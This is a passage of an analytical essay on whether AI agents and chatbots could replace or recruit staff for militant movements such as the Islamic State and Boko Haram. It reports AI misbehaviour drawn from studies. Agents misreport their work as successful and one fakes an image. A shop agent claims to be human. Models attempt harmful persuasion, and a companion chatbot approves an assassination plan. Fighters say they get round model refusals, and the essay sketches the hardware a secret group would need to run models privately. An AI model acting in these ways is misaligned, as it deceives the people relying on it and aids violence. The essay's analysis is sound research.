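AI agents are the obvious replacement for the Islamic State's office staff. But a clerk has to get things right day after day, mostly unsupervised, and one brilliant answer is weak evidence that an agent can do that. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have tested agents by having them run a shop, run a charity campaign or do ordinary office work.

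### Running a shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a mini-fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. It lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

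Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and better tools. This time the shop made a profit. Anthropic had also added a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, to stop the shopkeeper giving things away. It approved most of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Requiring the shopkeeper to follow a fixed procedure before quoting a price helped more than the manager did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, legal problems and manipulation by humans remained serious obstacles.

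By April 2026 Anthropic had moved on to a marketplace, the last of the three trials described in *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). All three used real money and real goods.

The office shop's customers were AI company staff who enjoyed tricking the agent that ran it, so an agent in an ordinary shop would probably have had an easier time. A movement's agents would not, because the police have a much stronger motive to manipulate them than the shop's customers had to get cheap tungsten.

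### Raising money and organising an event

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals on the internet. Each has its own computer, and they coordinate in a shared chat. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first 30 days, when four agents raised about $2,000 for a charity of their choice while human visitors talked to them in the chat.

AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* adds that the agents brought 23 people to a live event in a San Francisco park, again with active human help in the chat. After the organisers closed the chat to humans, the agents made $200 selling their own merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed. The models from spring 2025 invented contact lists and got sidetracked by spreadsheets, but by winter newer models mostly stayed on task.

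The agents raised only $510 in the 2026 fundraiser, about a quarter of the earlier total, even though they were more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest. The earlier donors had mostly been people who followed the agents' progress, and in 2026 visitors could no longer join in the chat. AI agents had also become a normal part of office life, so a fundraiser run by them was less of a novelty.

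The agents also worked under a restriction that a movement would ignore. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, one of them, gemini-3-1-pro, explained that the administrators had banned unsolicited messages to humans. By then the campaign had 12 donors, who had given about $27 each. Mass emails would probably have brought in more. Still, income fell even as the agents got better at the work, which is evidence against the view that fundraising is mostly a matter of labour.

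### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a much larger test, with 240 real projects from freelancers on the job site Upwork, such as product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

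When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On Scale Labs' October leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.25 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 20.83 per cent.

Better models account for only part of this rise. The testers also raised the maximum spending per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. They provided more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. A movement could make the same changes, so the higher scores are still the relevant ones.

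The four-fifths failure rate can't be applied directly to a movement's office work, because the index includes a lot of 3D modelling and design, where software still struggles. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the early successes included audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which are closer to what a propaganda office needs. The best agents now score above 99 per cent on another of the company's tests, which covers well-defined programming tasks.

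The index is also too generous to AI in one respect, because it leaves out projects that involve physical work, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge. A cadre's job usually involves all three. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such an index are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

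### A day at the office

Several tests from 2026 put agents inside a simulated organisation. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes one with 56 fictional companies, each with a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. An agent works a nine-hour day as new requests arrive. To pass, it must do everything required without doing anything forbidden.

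Under this strict rule, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6 per cent of the days, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20 per cent. If failures on different days were unrelated, even the best agent would have only about a one in six chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure.

Agents have particular trouble following long rulebooks. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Chen (2026) gave agents routine work in finance, insurance and similar fields, under written procedures of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 configurations followed all the rules in 36.2 per cent of trials. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result. Others let a plausible request from someone in the office override the rules, a weakness that a police officer posing as a supporter could exploit.

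Agents also have difficulty getting information from colleagues. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan 2026), they had to write software after collecting the requirements from 26 simulated co-workers. The two leading models passed about 63 per cent of the tests of new features but completed fewer than 8 per cent of the assignments. When given all the requirements at the start, they passed more tests but completed no more assignments. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents' pass rate fell from 76.7 to 68.0 per cent when they had to work with everything an employee could see.

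*CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) found that five models answered questions about an organisation's records less well as the collections approached a realistic size, with the largest holding over 230,000 documents. This matters less for the Islamic State's payroll than for its correspondence. An agent can search a spreadsheet of 60,000 names with an ordinary computer program, whose accuracy does not fall as the list gets longer.

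All of these companies were fictional, but the research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, which included designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, but every piece of work would still have needed to be revised or discarded. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a repeat of the exercise in November with newer models, none of which met the standard.

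A movement might accept lower-quality work from AI agents than other organisations would. The Islamic State's propaganda was famous even though the group's own media committee gave many of its videos poor marks. Mediocre work is tolerable in a poster but could be disastrous in a list of suspected spies.

### Why long jobs go wrong

Suppose a job has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. The chance of a flawless run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. On average there will be two mistakes. If somebody checks each step and corrects the errors they notice, the odds improve quickly:

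| Share of errors that checking catches | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Half | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

This treats the errors as independent, but in real work an early mistake often spoils the work that follows. In the Epoch trial, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, and a human who read only the finished report might have believed it.

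Task length only partly explains why agents fail. The research organisation METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a given chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in February 2026, had a horizon of about 14 and a half hours at a 50 per cent success rate. Its horizon at 80 per cent was just over one hour, but would have been about 4.7 hours if agents failed at a steady rate per hour. The agent must therefore fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that took humans longer.

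METR's figures come mainly from software and research tasks, and stronger models have appeared since. The highest figures were already uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind the original calculation took humans eight hours or less, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says even the updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

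The obvious remedy is to check the agents' work, though the members could inspect only a small sample and other agents would have to check the rest. In the opening example, each of the fifty members has about 205 agents. If every agent takes 200 steps a day and a member spends ten seconds checking each step, the checking would take each member about 114 hours a day.

Agents can improve other agents' work by criticising it, but they miss some serious faults. The Center for AI Safety found that a critic agent improved the freelance work, because the agents doing it tended to be too optimistic about their own results. But an AI judge asked to decide whether clients would accept the work passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, when the 3D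 model was a malformed lump. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which current agents aren't good at.

The worst errors are those that agents report as successes. In Xuan's trial, 31 per cent of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. Chen's agents sometimes reported following rules that they had broken.

### The Islamic State's payroll, row by row

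These results allow a rough judgement on each job in the Islamic State's inventory. The table uses Milton's approximate headcounts for Iraq in late 2016. The number of men saved is a guess based on how much of each department's work could be done at a desk, allowing for some people who would stay to check the agents.

| Department or group | Men | Verdict | Men saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiery | 26,500 | Not replaceable, apart from some clerks and planners | 400 |
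| Judgment and Grievances | 2,130 | Not replaceable, apart from some court clerks | 60 |
| Public Security | 625 | Analysis replaceable with human checking; arrests not | 125 |
| Education | 620 | Not replaceable: somebody has to run the classroom | 0 |
| Hisbah | 530 | Not replaceable | 0 |
| Services | 385 | Not replaceable | 0 |
| Alms | 365 | Assessments replaceable with human checking; collection not | 120 |
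| Prison workers | 325 | Not replaceable | 0 |
| Preaching and Mosques | 320 | Not replaceable, though agents could draft sermons | 0 |
| Health | 240 | Not replaceable | 0 |
| Agriculture | 230 | Leases replaceable with human checking; field visits not | 115 |
| Resources | 215 | Not replaceable | 0 |
| Real Estate | 160 | Registers replaceable with human checking; inspections not | 80 |
| Media | 140 | Editing replaceable with human checking; filming not | 70 |
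| Spoils and Plunder | 135 | Accounts replaceable with human checking; storage not | 45 |
| Communications Committee | 100 | Unclear | 0 |
| Treasury | 80 | Replaceable with human checking | 60 |
| Online recruiters | Unknown | Messages replaceable with human checking; personal example not | Unknown |
| Residents who stayed on | Unknown | Mostly not replaceable | Unknown |

AI agents cannot yet replace a whole department unless their work is checked. They can probably do some individual tasks unchecked, such as translating a routine announcement or drawing a simple chart.

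The total is about 1,075 men out of 33,100, or 3 per cent. The biggest uncertainty is the army, because the lists don't show how many soldiers worked at desks. The table assumes that 3 per cent did and that agents would replace half of them. If agents instead replaced a tenth of the army and everybody in the seven departments that mainly handled information, the total would be about 4,400 men, or 13 per cent. That estimate is far too generous, because the agents would also have to collect alms and arrest spies.

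The Islamic State would probably have sent the spare clerks to the front, as it did with other civilian staff late in the war. An extra 1,075 fighters would have enlarged its Iraqi army by about 4 per cent, which would not have been enough to hold Mosul.

A movement that doesn't yet govern anything doesn't tax harvests or guard prisons, so writing, translation and accounts make up more of its work than they do for a movement that governs. Agents would therefore do the work of a larger share of its people, at a stage when it has fewer of them.

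### What a group could run in private

The strongest models are expensive to use heavily. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, or about $35 an hour. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that GPT-6 Astra cost less than $6 an hour.

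Even $6 an hour is a lot for a movement. The Islamic State's basic pay was around $50 a month, or about 33 cents an hour if its clerks worked the same hours as an American employee. An agent would have to do more than 18 times as much work in an hour as a clerk to be cheaper. It might manage that when translating, but is unlikely to when it has to wait for a reply from a provincial office. Using agents would therefore reduce a movement's need for people more reliably than it would save money. The fifty are trying to replace 90 million hours of work a year, which at $6 an hour would cost about $540 million, more than half of Aum's fortune.

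These prices will probably fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Even at lower prices, a secret group would want to hide its work from AI providers, so it would have to run an open-weight model.

The best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months before, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models of that spring completed between 4 and 8 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, while the leaders in October completed 21 per cent. If the gap is the same for office work, which it may not be, a group that used open-weight models for privacy would give up more than half of what agents can do, at least until the next open-weight release.

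It would also need hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven, and the standard server has eight. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and might run a few dozen agents at once, depending on how much each has to read. Smaller models run on a good desktop computer, but they make more mistakes.

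One server would be plenty for a small movement's translations, leaflets and accounts. At fifty agents per server, the 10,000 agents in the opening example would need 200 servers with 1,600 chips, about twelve times the most optimistic estimate. Each server can draw around ten kilowatts, so together they would use more electricity than a thousand homes, and the power company would want to identify who was paying for it.

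## Boko Haram's AI units

At least one armed movement, Boko Haram, already uses AI in its daily work. The jihadist movement has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, in a conflict that has killed about 43,000 people. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and a group usually known by its Arabic initials, JAS.

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a field study of how both factions use AI. The title quotes a former commander. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) points out that researchers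 had previously worked mostly from traces in online forums and Telegram groups, which mainly showed propaganda.

### The witnesses

Few people will talk about this subject, and even after almost a decade of work on Boko Haram, Juelich needed a lot of time to win the men's trust. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were well placed to see how the factions used AI, but they aren't a random sample of the movement, so their answers can't show what share of its attacks involved AI.

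Press accounts disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 puts the last one in mid-2025. But Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. According to a news agency report, eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, the men described events from 2023 and 2024, and only one could speak about 2025, which may explain the confusion. So Juelich probably did the interviews in 2025 and 2026, with men who had mostly left by the end of 2024.

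This matters because AI has improved enormously since then. The men were describing chatbots that answered questions, not AI agents.

### How the units worked

Foreigners taught ISWAP to use AI. One former commander remembered dozens of members sitting around a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" taught them to use chatbots. The visitors were probably members of the Islamic State's network, according to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026). They supplied laptops, set up accounts and later gave more help. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. Former members said the visits went on from 2023 to 2025, though the evidence for 2025 must be thin if only one man could speak about it. Former members of JAS described similar training from different jihadist contacts.

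Both factions then created their own AI units behind the front. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. The factions staffed them with trusted senior people, such as bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. The units put questions to AI models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other commanders. They also managed paid subscriptions to several services, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. The models included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

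Ordinary fighters generally could not use these tools. They sent their questions up to a commander or the AI unit and received the answers back. Small Wars Journal explains that the leaders limited access to keep oversight. Anyone with a phone can use the technology, but restricting it makes sense for leaders who have trouble controlling their members, because a fighter who can get a plan of attack from a chatbot has less need of his commander.

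### What the units asked

The units asked AI models for help before, during and after operations. They wanted to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, make explosives more powerful, organise supplies, avoid detection and work out why an attack had failed. Juelich told AFP that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new to the fighters, who already had the internet and experienced commanders. The models refused some requests, but the men said that trained users could usually get round the refusals. Juelich did not test whether this was still possible with the latest models.

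Ingram's *The handler was the app* retells one of the clearest examples. ISWAP's fighters kept dying in the trenches around army bases, and a commander who had seen a motorcycle jump in a film asked a chatbot how to do the same. The chatbot supplied a method, mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and jumped until they stopped falling in.

A source of answers like this could still be valuable. One former fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you." Unlike Aum's secretive weapons makers, ISWAP's specialists could ask an outsider for advice at any time.

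A chatbot might also help a movement cope with the loss of its experts. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State's car bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. AI can keep some of the dead engineers' textbook knowledge available, though it can't give their successors the same practical experience.

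### Twenty fighters instead of 200

The nearest thing to evidence that AI lets a movement manage with fewer people is the recollection of one man, whom Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* identifies as a former member of ISWAP. He said the group once sent 200 fighters into an attack because it had plenty of men, and 60 of them died. With AI's help, he said, the group learned that "it sometimes makes sense to only send 20".

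The same force could mount ten times as many attacks if 20 men could always do the work of 200, but he said "sometimes", and he compared only how many men were sent, not what they achieved. It is also hard to know how much of the change was due to the AI. Losing 30 per cent of an attacking force would make most commanders consider sending fewer men, and the advantages of small, well-coordinated units are well known. Using the AI may have led the group's commanders to change sooner, or it may have confirmed what they had already learned from the deaths.

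Even if his account is entirely accurate, the faction still needed the 180 men who stayed behind. A faction that controls territory needs people to guard camps, hold roads and collect taxes, as well as to carry out raids. The Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, reports in *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* that each military leader commands around 400 fighters. Ambrose (2025) reports in *200 Militants Killed in Clash* that a single clash between the two factions killed more than 200 fighters in November 2025. The factions were therefore still using large forces well after the AI training began, at least against each other.

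### How far to trust the testimony

All of this comes from people's memories. Ingram, a former US State Department official, points out that the study has no server logs or forensic evidence, and no proof that the fighters became more lethal. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former fighters may also have reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting to seem important or to shift some of the blame for a bomb onto a machine.

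The evidence about how the units were organised is stronger than the evidence about their results. Men from two warring factions with different trainers described much the same arrangement of small units and restricted access. They would have known who was allowed to use the laptops, but would have found it much harder to know whether an attack succeeded because of a chatbot's advice.

To find that out, somebody would have to compare similar groups with and without AI, or the same group's record before and after. ISWAP has made what *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025) calls a "comeback", but a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because the Institute for Security Studies credits the movement's resurgence to its human intelligence networks. Some of its agents live as farmers, traders or artisans among the people they report on. Commanders send several men into a target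 community days before an attack. The factions also get information from relatives and friends. A chatbot can't do any of these jobs, and any of them could have made the attacks more successful.

The AI companies may be able to check part of the story, since the units used commercial accounts. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers hold different pieces of the evidence, and proposed a centre where they could combine them. OpenAI says it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. According to the former members, both factions used rented models despite the risk that a provider would notice them.

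### Was terrorist use really so minor?

Before the study appeared, most specialists thought that terrorists were adopting AI slowly and largely for propaganda, and that the stakes and impact were low. Wells's *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) tried to explain the "relatively slow adoption rate". In the spring of 2026, Broekaert and Clarke still found that propaganda and radicalisation were the main uses. They saw Islamic State supporters discussing AI-assisted attacks, but little sign that anyone had carried them out. They concluded that AI made the worst imaginable attacks more serious, but the more likely uses only moderately more serious.

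Juelich's study contradicts much of this picture. By 2024, at least two factions were using AI for much more than propaganda, and they supported this work with budgets, staff and training. Broekaert and Clarke describe supporters trying out a new technology before the organisation approves it, but in Nigeria the organisation took the lead by sending trainers to the commanders. Researchers who watched supporters' chat rooms were probably looking in the wrong place. CSIS had good reasons to expect slow adoption, including the shortage of scientists and engineers in most terrorist groups, but ISWAP reduced that problem by bringing in outside help.

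Some of the questions the factions asked AI were about killing people. But the judgement that AI had little impact could still be right, because nobody has measured the impact. The factions used AI for conventional attacks of a kind they already knew how to carry out. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction has acquired chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

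Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that the danger is real but hard to measure. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported counterterrorism organisation, reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that about a third of nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models gave real help with terrorism beyond what an ordinary search would find. It has also recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. The death toll includes everyone who died in those attacks, some of whom the attackers might well have killed without AI.

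### The Islamic State's hurry and al-Qaeda's patience

The Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the two main jihadist networks, both teach their supporters to use AI. US lawmakers heard in 2025 that each had held training workshops (Fortune, 2025). *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026) compares their propaganda, guides and strategic writing, and finds that the Islamic State seeks quick, visible results while al-Qaeda is more deliberate.

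In June 2025 the magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch declared using AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The publishers soon withdrew the claim that it was a duty, reportedly because other jihadist groups ridiculed it, but they kept the magazine's advice on using AI. Much of that advice was weak. Broekaert and Clarke found a suggestion to use AI to come up with permissible businesses, such as modest fashion. A detection tool classified one passage urging Muslims to adopt AI as entirely AI-written.

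Supporters had already argued over whether they could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. After one of them made a video with an AI newsreader in 2024, others blurred the newsreader's face in later videos, apparently to respect a religious ban on making images of living beings.

Al-Qaeda's supporters also publish practical guides, including one on chatbots in 2024. But the Anaziat Foundation, a media outlet that supports al-Qaeda, devoted six instalments of a 2025 series to Arabic translations of Western writing on AI, cyberwar and technological change. Two of these texts discuss whether AI could change the nature of war. Harmouch links this interest to al-Qaeda's belief that willpower and endurance can outlast an enemy with better technology. Some channels linked to al-Qaeda also rejected AI as a substitute for religious scholars, saying that people who relied on it for religious research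 showed ignorance.

Public statements like these are a poor guide to what armed groups do in private. The Afghan branch used its magazine to tell every believer to learn AI, but it was addressing scattered supporters whom nobody commanded. ISWAP, the Nigerian province, was running an army and kept most of its fighters away from AI. The magazine also did not discuss using AI to plan attacks, although the Islamic State's trainers had reportedly been teaching this in Nigeria for about two years by then.

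### New posts for trusted people

In Nigeria, cadres used AI for advice, which created a new job for some of them. Each faction moved bomb-makers and engineers, who must be among the hardest people to replace, into a unit that asked the AI questions on everyone else's behalf. This also strengthened the hierarchy, because commanders controlled who could ask for advice and who received it.

Chatbots may have come closer to replacing people outside the organisation. Wanndy, a Malaysian recruiter in Syria, used to guide attackers at home from his phone. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that lone attackers now get some of that support from chatbots, but he did not think chatbots had replaced humans.

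Present-day AI agents could probably do more of a unit's own work than the chatbots of 2024 could, such as sorting the questions and drafting the advice. If they cut a unit from 20 people to five, the faction would need 15 fewer people, in an army where one commander has about 400.

Those who remained could also learn which bases the faction is studying, which weapons don't work and which attacks went wrong, because questions from many commanders pass through the unit. An informant there would be far more useful to the Nigerian army than one among the ordinary fighters. The leaders tried to prevent this by choosing people they already trusted, but the Socialist Revolutionaries had also trusted Azef, who was a police informant.

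## Chatbots as recruiters

Boko Haram's AI units advised men who had already joined, but a movement also has to recruit new people. A human recruiter such as Wanndy can talk to only a few of them at a time, a limit chatbots don't have. Chatbots have already been involved in several terrorism cases, though they usually did less than a reader would think from the headlines.

### A companion called Sarai

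On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow, and he said he had come to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and radicalisation, reports that the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages, over 200 a day.

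It is very unlikely that a chatbot gave Chail the idea of assassinating the Queen, though his case has become the standard example of a chatbot radicalising somebody. According to Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in British-ruled India. He then applied for police and army jobs to get closer to his target. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. When he told Sarai, his Replika chatbot, that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise", according to the prosecution's account reported by The Journal, an Irish news site.

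By then he was losing touch with reality, and the chatbot gave him company and approval. He wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him. He came to believe it was an angel he would join after death, and he told a psychiatrist this was quite a big motive.

The chatbot may also have helped stop him. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, changed his mind and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up, and sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure hospital. Chail's cause combined colonial history with *Star Wars*, and Hilliard mentioned no organisation behind him in the sentencing remarks.

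### Three teenagers in Singapore

Yeo (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Recruit* that in 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after extensive interactions with chatbots. The official accounts of these cases are less dramatic than Yeo's.

One of them appears to be a 17-year-old boy who had a chatbot write his pledge and attack manifesto, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals*. He had started with human preachers. A 2024 Singapore government notice, CPRO's *Issuance of Order of Detention Under the Internal Security Act*, says he came across foreign radicals in August 2023 while looking for religious knowledge online.

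The other was probably a 15-year-old girl. In early 2025 the authorities gave her a Restriction Order, which limits travel and internet use, rather than detaining her. According to the Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Orders under Internal Security Act (ISA)* (2025), she found Islamic State propaganda in June 2023 and believed in the group within weeks. She wanted to marry a fighter, learned that she would have to pledge allegiance first, and in July pledged it to "an ISIS chatbot".

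Of these cases, this one comes closest to a movement enrolling someone by chatbot. However, the department doesn't identify who ran the chatbot or describe any long conversation with it, and it could have been a simple scripted program. The girl pledged herself to Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who had died in 2019, so probably nobody in the organisation was checking pledges.

Her personal ties to the movement were with people. Over the next year and a half she had at least eight short online romances with Islamic State supporters abroad, including an alleged fighter in Syria. She looked up flights three times but never went. She also shared propaganda with schoolmates, none of whom took it seriously. She considered herself a member, but the Islamic State seems to have gained little from her except reposts.

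The third teenager, a far-right boy of 17 who wanted to attack mosques, had asked a chatbot for instructions. But according to RSIS, the research school where Yeo works, the government judged in 2025 that AI had not yet featured in attack plots in Singapore, though it was appearing in cases of young people who radicalised themselves.

According to The New Republic, researchers have counted at least five cases worldwide of lone extremists consulting chatbots before attacks, including one in Singapore. The magazine finds another American case, that of a man named Gavalas, more troubling because it suggests that a chatbot can push a vulnerable person towards extremism in the first place. The likely result, it argues, is a violent personal mythology, which would be of little use to a party with a programme. No group has been shown to have run the chatbot in any of these cases, and in July 2026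 Yeo knew of no evidence that any organisation was using chatbots to radicalise people.

### A belief with no recruiter

"Spiralism" is the nearest thing to a movement that chatbots started by themselves. In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users, mostly those using the GPT-4o model, began to have long mystical conversations with it about spirals, recursion and awakened machines. In September, the writer Adele Lopez described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The chatbot would take on a persona with a name and a mission, and the user would post its manifestos online. Some users also shared prompts that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

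So people did unpaid propaganda work for a doctrine that no human leader had written or asked them to spread. That is real evidence for the power of chatbots, but a tiny fraction of users could account for it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by that autumn, and although nobody knows how many took up spiralism, one in 100,000 would have been 8,000 people.

Spiralists also had no common programme, no leadership and nobody who could expel them. OpenAI owned the chatbot they treated as a prophet, and when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the model's devotees could only complain. The company brought the model back for paying users within days because many other customers had complained too.

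### What the experiments measured

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of control groups. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained.

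In this experiment, tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point to its persuasive effect, although much of the worry about AI recruitment assumes that a chatbot will find the perfect argument for each person. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a movement would not need the best commercial model.

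Chatbots have smaller effects on candidate preference, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around ten points.

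Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist doctrine. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still down two months later.

A newer experiment with nearly 3,000 participants tested whether this also works in reverse. GPT-4o was "just as effective at increasing belief", according to *From Discovery to Deployment*, a newsletter from the research organisation FAR.AI. A corrective conversation undid the new beliefs. That is reassuring, but it also means that the experiment can't show how long they would have lasted without correction.

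Researchers can't ethically try to recruit people into a terrorist group, so FAR.AI tested whether models would make the attempt, regardless of how persuasive their messages were. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told each model to persuade a simulated person of 600 statements, 100 of which were plainly harmful, such as calls for mass murder or torture. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person of 59 of those 100, although it refused every time the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts. GPT-4o also judged which messages counted as attempts, including its own, but it agreed with human judges 84 per cent of the time, and other models gave similar totals when they judged its messages.

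The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90 per cent of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25 per cent on its high one. All three companies have since released newer models. The improvement shows that providers can fix this if they work at it, but a movement could still use an open-weight model retrained to refuse less.

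Companion apps may be a weaker point, because their makers design them to agree with the user. For *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, a researcher played seven kinds of aggrieved user on the app Ourdream AI in September 2025, following a script that escalated from complaint to explicit violence. In 28 per cent of the conversations, the user reached the end of the script with little or no discouragement. The app encouraged the Islamist and the "accelerationist", who wants to hasten society's collapse, but mostly pushed back against the far-right user. The researcher ran each combination of user and companion only three times, so these differences are very rough. Because the user's side was scripted, the test could not show whether the app's replies would have changed anyone's mind.

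### Why ten points is not a recruit

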